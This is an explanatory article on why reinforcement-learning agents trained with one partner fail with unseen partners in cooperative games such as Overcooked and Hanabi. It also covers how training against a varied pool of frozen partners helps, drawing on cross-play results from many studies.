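# Cooperating with unseen partners: why trained policies fail with strangers and what partner diversity in training does about it

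## What does it mean to cooperate with an unseen partner?

An agent, a program that controls one of the players in a game, cooperates with an unseen partner when it works well with a teammate that took no part in its training. That teammate may be another program or a person. The problem belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn to act in a shared environment. Researchers mostly study it in small cooperative games, where every team gets a score and they can easily swap one partner for another and keep everything else the same. According to *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani, 2025), one of the most prominent remedies is to train the agent with a varied population of partners instead of a single one.

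The games are common-payoff games, in which all players receive the same reward, so nobody can gain at a teammate's expense. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small examples to show that an opponent's mistake can only help a player, while a partner's mistake hurts the whole team. In the competitive game, a program takes the branch that guarantees it 3 points against a perfect opponent. The human opponent blunders, and the program gets 7. In the common-payoff game, the program takes a branch that gives both players 8 points if the person then makes the best choice. The person chooses badly, and both get 1.

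A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action from what it has observed so far. In this research, the policy is usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The policy plays many games, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Training aims to increase the return, which is the total reward the team collects in one game. The result also depends on the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. The seed determines things like the network's initial weights, so two runs of identical code with different seeds can produce different policies.

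Training a policy for a two-player game requires a second player, and the simplest choice is a copy of the policy itself, which is called self-play. If the two players have different roles, the algorithm can train one policy for each role, and "self-play" then refers to the pair that trained together. The term also refers to testing such a pair by having them play the game for a score.

### The rules of Overcooked and Hanabi

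Most of the evidence comes from two games. Carroll and colleagues built the first, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, for research. Two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving counter, which earns both of them 20 points. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact" with whatever is in front of it. In the original experiments, the team had 400 steps per game to serve as many soups as it could.

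The recipe is simple, so the difficulty comes from the kitchen's layout. Of the five original kitchens, Cramped Room is so tight that the cooks easily collide. In Coordination Ring, they have to keep out of each other's way while travelling between opposite corners. In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is better placed to fill pots and the other to serve, and the team does best if each takes the job that suits their position. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the cooks do better if they pass onions across the counter instead of carrying them around it, which is a less obvious plan. A good partner in Overcooked therefore has to predict where the other cook will step next and recognize which job that cook has taken on. A newer version, Overcooked V2, includes kitchens in which the partners must work out a shared way of doing things during the game.

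Hanabi is a card game for two to five players, and it poses a different difficulty: players see everyone's cards except their own. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, proposed it as a test for AI and set out the rules. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, and scores a point per card, so the maximum is 25. (Some shuffles make 25 impossible.) In two-player and three-player games each player holds five cards. On each turn a player does one of three things:

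- give a hint, which points out all of a teammate's cards of one colour or one rank and costs one of eight shared information tokens
- discard a card, which recovers a token
- play a card, which costs the team one of its three lives if the card does not fit.

Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores zero. In much of the research, the team instead keeps the points from cards already played, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

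Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints, too few to tell players the colour and rank of all 25 cards they need to play, so players must also infer information from each other's choice of actions. Suppose a player holds one red card, a 1 that can be played now, and a teammate hints "red". The hint reveals only the colour, but the player can reason that nobody would use a hint on that card unless it were playable. Experienced players also use a move called the finesse. One player gives a second player a hint that would lead them to play a card too early, because the card below it hasn't been played. A third player sees the mistake coming, concludes that the missing card must be in their own hand, and plays it first, so one hint leads to two successful plays.

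None of this works unless both partners attach the same meaning to the same act. Such a shared meaning is a convention, one of several ways to coordinate that work equally well as long as both partners follow the same one. People are careful about conventions with strangers. The blog post *A Cooperative Benchmark*, which announced the Hanabi software that Bard and colleagues released, describes how players in a new group take fewer risks and may avoid finesses altogether or wait for a teammate to start one.

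### How to read a cross-play table

Write J(a, b) for the average return when policy a takes the first seat and policy b the second. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that the team shares at each step, then

J(a, b) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E is the average over everything random in the game, such as the shuffle of the deck. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Values below 1 make later rewards count for less, and with γ = 1 the return is the total score. The self-play return of a is J(a, a). A best response to b is a policy x that maximizes J(x, b), and a best response to a mixture of partners is a policy that maximizes the average return over that mixture.

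Cross-play means scoring policies together that were trained separately. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the usual recipe. Train the same method several times with different seeds, let every policy play with every other, and enter the results in a square table. An invented example for three runs of a Hanabi method looks like this, with the first player in the rows and the second in the columns:

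| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Run A** | 22 | 3 | 17 |
| **Run B** | 1 | 24 | 2 |
| **Run C** | 19 | 6 | 23 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the self-play scores, which average 23. The other six cells hold the scores for inter-seed cross-play, meaning cross-play between runs that differ only in their seed. They average 8. The difference of 15 points is the gap the field tries to close. A large gap indicates that the policies rely on arbitrary conventions from their own training.

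Almost no pair in the table scores near the average of 8. Runs A and C score quite well together, and run B fails with both. Real experiments can produce this pattern. *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022) reports that policies in a small game of hints and guesses formed clusters. Cross-play scores nearly equalled self-play scores within a cluster but fell close to zero across clusters.

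In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) report a large gap between self-play and cross-play scores in Hanabi. They trained twelve agents with one self-play method, using four network designs and three seeds for each, and ran 10,000 games per pairing. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) point out that newer methods have since reached high cross-play scores in Hanabi, but most of them still did badly in Overcooked V2.

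The gap between self-play and cross-play scores means little without the scores themselves. On one Overcooked V2 kitchen, Chirra and colleagues report that ordinary self-play training scored 172 in self-play and 36 in cross-play. Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with a pool of partners, scored 22 and 1. Its gap is far smaller only because it failed at the task with everyone. Policies that the language model GPT-6 Astra wrote as program code scored 198 and 191 on the same kitchen, so they performed well and also had a small gap.

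### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

Two research communities have defined the problem, and their definitions differ in what they assume about the partner.

The older one is ad hoc teamwork. Bowling and McCracken introduced the idea in 2005, and Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) posed it as a formal challenge in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*. Their opening example is a bicycle accident in a foreign park. Several passers-by want to help, but they share no language and none of them knows who has a phone or first-aid training. A good teammate quickly assesses the others and takes whatever role is left. The teammates can be of any kind, including old programs that nobody can change any more, and the agent may learn about them during the game. In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) assume that the agent has had no chance to coordinate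 beforehand, cannot control its teammates, and shares a common objective with them. Teammates may also have goals of their own, as long as these do not conflict with the shared objective.

Stone and colleagues also specified a test for comparing two candidates as ad hoc teammates. From a pool of potential teammates, the evaluator draws a team that can do the task, removes one member at random, and records the team's score with each candidate in the empty place. After many rounds, the candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate for that pool, though a different pool could reverse the ranking.

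Zero-shot coordination is the newer definition. Hu and colleagues imagine several designers, such as rival makers of self-driving cars, whose agents will have to deal with each other in situations nobody can foresee. The designers cannot train their agents together and can only agree in advance on a learning method. The problem is which method to choose. The agents meet once, with no time to update their policies. Hu and colleagues assume that the partner was also built to work with strangers, so it cannot be just any agent.

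A toy game shows how much depends on that assumption. Two players who cannot talk each pull one of ten levers, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play will settle on one of the nine better levers, but different runs may settle on different ones. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) compares what each definition recommends. An ad hoc agent whose teammates come from such self-play runs can do no better than pick among the nine, which scores about 0.11 on average. Two agents built for zero-shot coordination both pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out, and score 0.9 every time, though the same choice would score nothing with the self-play partners.

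The ban on learning during play fixes the policy, but a policy with a memory can still respond to what its partner has done so far. Treutlein and colleagues note that in many settings the best zero-shot policies establish a convention within the game. Bard and colleagues had earlier proposed an intermediate setting for Hanabi, in which the agent first observes ten games that its new teammates play among themselves.

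Later papers use the terms "zero-shot coordination" and "ad hoc teamwork" inconsistently. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) use "zero-shot coordination" for partners trained with the same algorithm and "ad hoc play" when the algorithms may differ. Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all teammates have an identical reward. *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* (2022) places it outside ad hoc teamwork, while *Making Friends in the Dark* (2023), in a similarly worded passage, calls it a "flavor" of ad hoc teamwork. *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries* (2022) treats the two terms as mostly synonymous.

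Researchers increasingly use "zero-shot coordination" in the wider sense of cooperating with a new partner from the first game, with no practice together and no further training. Loo and colleagues describe how newer work includes people and partners trained by other methods. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, review zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork together because the two fields have arrived at similar solutions. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) extends ad hoc teamwork to language models that coordinate in ordinary language. The partners a paper tested are a better guide to what it studied than the name it uses.

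### Who the unseen partners are

The unseen partner most similar to a trained policy is one from another run of the same method. Wolski and colleagues describe testing with such partners, or inter-seed testing, as standard practice. The test is easy to run, and a method whose own runs cannot work together is unlikely to work with other partners, although Chirra and colleagues stress that passing it is necessary but not sufficient. Policies from other training methods are less similar partners. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) calls the two tests intra-algorithm and inter-algorithm cross-play. Researchers also assemble pools of held-out partners, which they use only for testing, and vary the seed, the network design or the amount of training to make the members differ.

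Scripted bots follow rules that a programmer wrote. Some encode human habits. The Will-Hanabi bot, for example, follows the H-Group conventions, a written set of agreements popular among online Hanabi players. Scripted bots can fail when a partner plays unexpectedly. When Bard and colleagues tried to pair their trained agents with a bot named SmartBot, it crashed every time because the agents made moves that its rules treated as impossible.

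A human proxy is a policy trained to imitate recorded human play so that it can stand in for a person. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people for each Overcooked kitchen. They used half of these to build a model for training and the other half to build a separate proxy for testing. For Hanabi, Dizdarević and colleagues used 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. They trained a network to imitate the players, then improved it with reinforcement learning while penalising it for straying from the human style. They keep these proxies on their own server and allow 1,000 test games per registered entry, so that nobody can tune an agent to the proxies.

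Tests with people are the most direct and the most expensive, and they tend to be small. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, and had each play one game with each of two bots without telling them how the bots worked. Online recruitment makes larger groups practical. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), paid participants from two crowd-work platforms played three four-minute rounds, each with a different agent. The researchers slowed the agents to human speed and collected the team's score and ratings of workload, trust, coordination, satisfaction and how fluently the team worked.

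## Why does a policy trained with one partner fail with another?

A policy can fail with a new partner for four reasons. It may have learned one of several equally good conventions while the partner learned another. The partner's play may lead to situations that never came up in training. If the training partner always behaved the same way, training didn't reward the policy for observing its partner and adjusting. The policy may also depend on a partner who plays perfectly. In a full game these causes usually act together, but small examples and a few experiments can separate them.

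### Equally good conventions

A simpler version of the lever game, in which matching on any of the ten levers scores 1 point, isolates the problem of conventions. Hu and colleagues point out that strangers can only choose at random. They match one time in ten, so their average return is 0.1. The game lasts one move, takes no skill and offers no partner behaviour to observe, so the whole loss comes from having ten equally good answers.

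If one lever pays 0.9 instead, it stands out, and strangers who both choose it earn 0.9 every time. Self-play has no reason to choose it, because training maximizes J(a, a), which is 1 for each of the other nine levers and 0.9 for this one. When Hu and colleagues ran this game with 30 seeds, self-play agents earned 1 in training and failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. (Other-play, the training method they propose as a cure, does find the 0.9 lever.)

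Larger games have the same problem if they contain a symmetry, which is a relabelling of actions and observations that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping red and yellow throughout Hanabi is an example. If policy a follows some convention, applying a relabelling φ gives a policy φ(a) that follows the relabelled convention. Since J(φ(a), φ(a)) = J(a, a), self-play scores give no reason to prefer either policy. But J(a, φ(a)), the return when the two play together, can be far lower. Hanabi's five colours can be ordered in 120 ways, so a convention that relies on colours can have up to 119 equally good alternatives. In one pair that Hu and colleagues examined, an agent hinted a particular colour to make its partner discard the first card in its hand, but the partner took the hint as a signal to play the second.

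Players with clashing conventions can score lower than players with no convention. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-move game with three actions. Two players earn 2 points if both choose the first action or both choose the second, and lose 2 points if one chooses the first and the other the second. If either player chooses the third action, they earn 1 point. Self-play training settles on the first or second action. In a large population split evenly between the two, the average return is 0, because half the pairings earn 2 points and the other half lose 2. Players who always choose the third action earn 1 point with any partner.

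Separate runs sometimes settle on the same convention, however. *PopGen* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs had to meet at one of four landmarks. Each of five repetitions trained four self-play policies with different seeds. The four policies covered all the landmarks in only one repetition, and in another they all went west. Chance explains some of this, since four policies choosing at random would cover all four landmarks only about 9% of the time. They would all choose the same landmark only about 1 time in 64, so the experiment gives some evidence that training favours certain conventions. Either way, some pairs of strangers will agree by luck, and a cross-play average mixes their scores with those of pairs that clash.

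### Situations that never came up in training

Reinforcement learning improves a policy through the games it plays. With a single partner, those games cover only the situations the two create together. In any other situation the network still produces an action, but training has done little to make it a good one. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes this as a mismatch between objectives. Training maximizes the return of policies that have adapted to each other, while the test pairs a policy with a different partner, which changes the course of the game.

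Carroll and colleagues saw an example in Asymmetric Advantages, the Overcooked kitchen in which each cook is better placed for a different job. The kitchen has two pots, and their self-play agents used only the top one, while people used both. An agent would wait for its human partner to deliver a soup from the top pot while the person was busy filling the bottom one. An agent trained with a model of human play learned to use both pots.

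The same thing can happen without self-play. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) reports on several agents that used Rainbow, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and each trained with one rule-based bot. When these agents played with copies of themselves, all but one scored below 5 out of 25. Most did worse with their own copies than Rainbow agents trained in self-play did with the rule-based bots. The paper also remarks that a bot with very stable play would be a good test partner but a poor training partner, because games with it would not produce many different situations.

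### Nothing to gain from watching the partner

Suppose a cook's partner always fetches a dish as soon as the soup is ready. A policy that checks whether the partner has gone for the dish gets the same reward as one that assumes it, so training does not favour checking. *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2022) describes agents of this kind as acting on an expectation about their partners instead of reacting to what the partners do.

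They also propose a way to measure how responsive an agent is, which they call transfer empowerment. In a state s it is

E(s) = max I(partner's action now; agent's next action | s)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one action reveals about the other, and the maximum runs over all the ways the partner could choose its action. E(s) is zero if the agent would do the same thing whatever its partner did. van der Heiden and colleagues added this quantity to the reward during training, and performance improved in three simulated tasks. Their aim was to keep agents that train together attentive to each other, so the result supports the diagnosis without showing that the bonus helps with strangers.

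More direct evidence comes from Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*. They trained agents with memory to play a modified Overcooked with partners who worked at different speeds, such as one who prepared ingredients quickly but served slowly. An extra action let the agent choose which of the two jobs its partner did, so it could score higher by finding out what the partner was good at. For comparison, the researchers trained one set of agents with a single unchanging partner and another with the full range of partners but no control over their jobs.

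The agents that trained with varied partners and could assign jobs did better with new partners than the agents that trained with a single partner, and they matched partners to jobs more accurately. Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict a partner's speed from the agent's memory, using 46 partners in five kitchens. The predictions were no better than a random baseline at the start of a game but improved as it went on, most of all for the agents with varied partners and control over jobs. Predictions were markedly worse for the agents without control, although they had trained with just as many kinds of partner. Variety alone, then, gave agents little reason to keep track of a partner when they could not use the information. These partners differed only in speed, so the result might not carry over to partners with different conventions.

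### A partner who is expected to play perfectly

The two small games that Carroll and colleagues use to compare opponents with partners show why it is safe to assume that an opponent plays perfectly, and why the same assumption is risky with a partner. Write u(x, y) for the program's reward when it takes branch x and the person responds with y. In the competitive game, the program looks for the branch with the best worst case and expects

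v = maxₓ min_y u(x, y)

which is 3 in the example. Since 3 is the lowest reward that the person can force in that branch, a blunder can only raise it, and in the example it rises to 7. In the game with a shared reward, a program that assumes a perfect partner expects

w = maxₓ max_y u(x, y)

which is 8. No response can improve on 8, so a mistake can only lower it, and the person's mistake leaves both of them with 1, the worst result in the game. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is why self-play programs could do so well against human experts in competitive games such as Go without meeting a person in training.

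The paper gives a similar example from Overcooked. A person stands near a finished soup and a supply of dishes, while the program faces a pot that still needs an onion. Because of the kitchen's layout, the fastest plan is for the person to turn round and fill the pot while the program serves the soup. But the person seems about to pick up a dish instead. A program that assumes perfect play will still expect the person to turn round, so it will go to fetch a dish too, leaving nobody to fill the pot.

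Carroll and colleagues also tested the assumption with an agent that had no training. Their planner calculated a nearly optimal joint plan for both cooks, took the first step, observed its partner's move and replanned. Paired with a copy of itself, it scored higher than the trained agents. With a human proxy, its score dropped far below that of a planner with an exact model of the proxy. Unfamiliar situations did not cause the drop, because the planner could replan from any position. Much of the drop seemed to come from timing, as the proxy moved far more slowly than the plan assumed. When the planner used an imperfect model of its partner, a second human model trained on different games from the proxy, it often got stuck in loops and scored little or nothing. The planners needed so much computation that the researchers could run them in only two kitchens.

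### How much a change of partner costs

In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced a measure of the loss, which they called joint-policy correlation. They ran the same experiment several times, changing only the random seed. Each run trained two policies side by side, one for each player, and each policy treated the other as just another part of its surroundings. The researchers then paired the first player from every run with the second player from every run and recorded the total reward of both players, averaged over 100 games. If D is the average for pairs that trained together and O the average for pairs from different runs, the proportional loss is

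R = (D − O) / D

In a game of laser tag on a small map, D was 30.44 and O was 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. The loss grew on larger maps, where the players could see less of the action, and reached 71.7% on the largest. Laser tag is not a common-payoff game, because players score by hitting each other with a beam. Lanctot and colleagues also tried a game of collecting apples and one in which both players had to reach their destinations. The losses were only 0.3% and 2.2%, presumably because the players had little need to coordinate.

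The formula gives a loss of 89% for the twelve Hanabi agents of Hu and colleagues, which averaged 23.97 with themselves and 2.52 with each other. The agents used SAD (Simplified Action Decoder), at the time one of the best self-play methods for Hanabi. Removing the worst agent raises the cross-play average only to 3.02, so a single bad run does not explain the result. But the agents differed in network design as well as seed, and experiments that change only the seed have found smaller losses. In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, ten SAD agents that differed only in seed averaged 14.12 in cross-play.

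The two sets of agents also had different training, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from network design. In the cooperative game Yokai, Wolski and colleagues varied many details of the training code, including the type of network, and found almost no effect. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version of the code and 4.85 with partners from other versions. All of these agents were trained with other-play, so the result may not hold for ordinary self-play.

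The size of the loss also depends heavily on the training method and the number of players, as these Hanabi results show:

| Method | Players | Differences between runs | Self-play | Cross-play | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2 | Network and seed | 23.97 | 2.52 | Hu and colleagues |
| SAD with card prediction | 2 | Network and seed | 24.09 | 17.65 | Hu and colleagues |
| Selected self-play bot | 2 | Seed | 23.99 | 20.99 | Hu and colleagues |
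| PPO, low entropy | 2 | Seed | 24.51 | 15.45 | Forkel and colleagues |
| PPO, higher entropy | 2 | Seed | 24.48 | 24.45 | Forkel and colleagues |
| PPO, low entropy | 4 | Seed | 24.59 | 0.31 | Forkel and colleagues |
| PPO, higher entropy | 4 | Seed | 24.34 | 24.10 | Forkel and colleagues |

In the second row, the agents also learned to predict whether a card was playable or safe to discard. Hu and colleagues think this encouraged the agents to act on what they knew about the cards instead of on private codes. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. "Entropy" is a bonus for keeping the choice of actions random during training, and raising it removed nearly all of the loss. With the low setting, the loss was much greater for four players than for two. That makes sense if each player comes from a different run, because four sets of conventions then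 have to match instead of two.

All seven self-play scores lie between 23.97 and 24.59, so they don't predict how well an agent will play with a stranger. An agent can also score well in cross-play and still play badly with people. Hu and colleagues chose the bot in the third row for its cross-play performance, where it averaged 20.99 with agents from other seeds. When the 20 board game club members each played a game with it, they averaged 9.15, and the team lost all its lives in 85% of the games.

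Results also vary between pairs of agents trained in the same way. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* tests a simple explanation, that an agent does well with a new partner who resembles its training partner. To measure the resemblance, the researchers have the agent play with the new partner. At each of the new partner's decisions, they work out what the training partner would have done after the same sequence of observations and actions. The similarity is the share of decisions on which the two partners agree:

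S = E[1 if both partners choose the same action, 0 otherwise]

The researchers trained 30 Hanabi agents, ten with each of three self-play methods, and tested all 900 pairings over 10,000 games each. Scores rose almost in a straight line with the similarity between the two agents. The correlation was between 0.874 and 0.905, depending on the method, where 1 is a perfect straight line. The pairings include each agent with itself, which raises the correlation somewhat.

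The finding fits both explanations, different conventions and unfamiliar situations, because a partner who acts differently may be using another convention and may also lead the game into situations the policy did not encounter in training. The correlation alone cannot show which matters more.

### Overcooked agents with human partners

In their main experiment, Carroll and colleagues measured the failure first with imitations of people and then with real people. They trained three agents in each of the five kitchens. The first trained in self-play. The second came from a population of three policies that trained with each other, while the algorithm repeatedly replaced the weakest with an altered copy of the best. The third trained with a model of human play. They then paired each agent with a human proxy built from separate recordings.

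The proxy is a weaker player than a trained agent, so a drop in score with it does not by itself prove that the agents coordinate badly. The researchers therefore trained one more agent directly with the proxy, as a benchmark for what a well-prepared partner could achieve. The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well with their training partners, but with the proxy they fell far short of this benchmark and struggled even to match a simple imitation of human play. The agent trained with the human model came much closer to the benchmark.

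The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model earned more than the other two in three kitchens and about as much as the better of them in the remaining two. Across all kitchens, its advantage was statistically significant over both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). That analysis leaves out 41 games. Some were incomplete, and in many, people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over the self-play agent narrowly misses significance (p = 0.06).

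The differences were smaller with people than with the proxy, and Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play and population-trained agents always carried a finished soup along the same route, even when a person was standing in the way, so people learned to move. In Coordination Ring, where the cooks travel around a loop, these agents usually relied on everyone moving in one direction for a given part of the job. They kept bumping into anyone who came the other way until that person gave in. A team score can hide this failure because only the person is adapting.

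The researchers also considered another explanation for their results. The human model acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so an agent trained with it encounters a wider range of situations, which might help whether or not the model resembles a person. They thought this unlikely because the planner could handle any situation and still did badly with the proxy, and because the population-trained agent, which should have been more robust, failed too. But they accepted that training on a wide enough set of situations might recover most of the lost performance, which later experiments tested. The population-trained agent's failure is also weak evidence against the wider-range explanation, because its population had only three members, all with the same network design, and replacing the weakest with a copy of the best tends to make such a group more alike.

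## How does training against a pool of partners help?

The usual remedy for these failures has two stages. Developers first train K partner policies and freeze them, so that their networks no longer change. They then train a new policy, the cooperator, which plays each game with a partner picked at random from this pool. Training maximizes the cooperator's average return over the pool:

F(c) = (1/K) Σₖ J(c, pₖ)

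Here c is the cooperator and p₁ to p_K are the frozen partners. If the two seats in the game differ, the cooperator plays in both and J is the average.

Self-play can raise its score by changing how both cooks move around the kitchen, but when the cooperator trains with a frozen partner, only the cooperator can change. If the partner always walks clockwise, the cooperator can score more only by fitting in with clockwise traffic. If another partner in the pool walks the other way, the cooperator has to cope with that too.

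### How the cooperator learns to recognize its partner

A frozen partner follows fixed rules, so from the cooperator's side it is part of the environment. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, write this as

P_p(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b P(s′ | s, a, b) p(b | o)

where s is the state of the game, s′ the next state, a the cooperator's action, b the partner's action and o what the partner observes. A pool of K partners therefore amounts to K slightly different environments. Nobody tells the cooperator which one it is in.

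It can work this out from what the partner has done so far. Suppose all K partners are equally likely at the start. Let P(h | k) be the probability that partner k would have acted as the current partner has in the history h. The probability that the partner is k is then

P(k | h) = P(h | k) / Σⱼ P(h | j)

and the best next action is the one that maximizes

Σₖ P(k | h) Qₖ(h, a)

where Qₖ(h, a) is the return to expect from action a if the partner is k. After a few clockwise steps, for example, the clockwise partners have most of the probability, and the actions that suit them have the highest expected return.

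A network without memory receives only the current observation, so it has to treat all partners who could produce that observation alike, while a network with memory can use earlier observations to treat them differently. Training pushes the network with memory towards behaviour similar to what the formulas would produce, even though nobody programs them in, because actions that suit the actual partner get more reward.

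Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained networks with memory to play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In any single round, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A network trained against opponents with randomly drawn rules learned to identify a new opponent's rule during the game and switch to the best response. In a second experiment, half the training games were against another learning network, and the two learned to cooperate. They ended in mutual defection if the researchers removed the random opponents or revealed at the start whom each network was facing. Weis and colleagues conclude that the networks learn to infer an opponent's strategy only if opponents vary and the network has to work out which one it is facing.

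### Why the partners are frozen

When many policies learn by playing each other in a common-payoff game, the population tends to settle on one convention. Suppose ten policies play the one-shot lever game in random pairs, and four of them pull lever A, three pull B and three pull C. If a policy can also be paired with a copy of itself, pulling A succeeds in 40% of games and pulling B or C in 30%. Learning therefore moves policies towards A, which makes A even more rewarding. Once all ten pull A, their partners are no more varied than in self-play.

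Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, give this loss of variety as a reason why jointly trained populations cooperate poorly with new people. Freezing the partners prevents this loss, provided they were trained separately beforehand. It also leaves all the adapting to the cooperator, whereas a partner that is still learning may come to accommodate the cooperator's habits.

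### An illustration with ten levers and ten rounds

A repeated version of the lever game shows what a policy can and cannot learn from a pool of partners. In this invented example, the ten levers are again equally good and a match earns 1 point, but the game lasts ten rounds, and after each round each player sees which lever the other pulled.

Suppose first that the partner is frozen and always pulls the same lever, which could be any of the ten. A policy trained with only one such partner learns to pull that partner's lever every time. With a new partner, it matches in all ten rounds with probability 1/10 and in none otherwise, so it earns 1.0 on average. A policy trained with all ten partners can instead copy the partner's last pull. Its first pull is still a guess, worth 0.1 on average, but it matches in the other nine rounds, so it earns 9.1 on average.

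The gain depends entirely on observing the partner's play during the game. If the players learned neither the pulls nor the scores until the end, every policy would average 1.0 with this pool, no matter how many partners it had trained with. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (2024) reports a similar contrast in lever games with noise. Two training methods gave nearly the same results in the one-shot game, but in the repeated game, some pairs trained with one method still failed to match in the last round, while pairs trained with the other almost always succeeded.

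Copying also works only with some partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a repeated game with five levers in which a player must use every lever once before reusing any. One partner repeats the order 2, 4, 3, 5, 1. A player who copied this partner's last pull would never match the partner after the first round, but a player who remembered the whole order could do so from the sixth round on.

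Even when copying is the right rule, a trained network may not learn it. Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, trained cooperators in a two-round game with ten levers and a pool of five partners, each of which always pulled its own lever. With these partners, the cooperators averaged 1.2 points, the maximum possible, because they had a one-in-five chance of matching in the first round and could always match in the second. Tested with partners for all ten levers, they averaged only 0.6, as they would if they still earned 1.2 with the five familiar partners and nothing with the other five. They had learned how to respond to five particular levers, but not the general rule of copying their partner.

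The researchers then relabelled the levers at random during training, so that the same five partners seemed to use all ten. The cooperators now earned 1.1 in both training and testing, the most they could earn when their partner might pull any of the ten.

The same study includes a larger test in Hanabi, with 13 agents trained by the self-play method SAD. Cooperators trained with one of these agents averaged 8.15 points with the others. Cooperators trained with six averaged 13.09 with the remaining seven, and relabelling the card colours during training raised this to 15.40. But the cooperators trained with relabelled colours also gave colour hints less often, so part of their gain may have come from avoiding hints that a stranger could misread, which takes no knowledge of the particular partner. This caution hurt them when they met a different group of agents that relied on colour hints.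 With those agents, they did worse than cooperators trained with SAD agents but without relabelling.

### When the partner adapts too

A cooperator trained with frozen partners learns to do all the adapting. In the invented ten-round game, it therefore plays badly with a copy of itself. If two copiers start on different levers, each moves to the lever the other has just left, and they keep swapping for the rest of the game. They score 10 if their first pulls match and 0 otherwise, so they average 1.0, no better than two players who never move.

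A little randomness solves the problem. Suppose that after a mismatch each player tosses a coin to decide whether to stay or to move to the other's lever, and that both stay after a match. A mismatch then turns into a match whenever exactly one of them moves, which happens half the time. The expected number of missed rounds is

0.9 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/512) ≈ 1.8

so the pair averages about 8.2. The averages for all pairings are:

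| | Never moves | Always copies | Tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Never moves** | 1.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 |
| **Always copies** | 9.1 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| **Tosses a coin** | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The coin-tosser does reasonably well with everyone, but training with frozen partners would not produce it. With a pool of partners who never move, copying scores 9.1 points and coin-tossing scores 8.2, so training favours copying, even though a copier fails when paired with another copier. The players in this example can choose well only if they consider how their partner will respond to them.

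Economists studied this problem long before researchers trained networks on it. Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, describe optimal play in repeated coordination games for players who are uncertain how their partners will choose among equally good outcomes. In some of their examples, the players treat an earlier success as a precedent. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, object that a precedent does not settle what to do next. If two players have just matched for the first time in a game with two options, they would match again if they both repeated their choices or both switched, so they need a further convention to choose between these plans.

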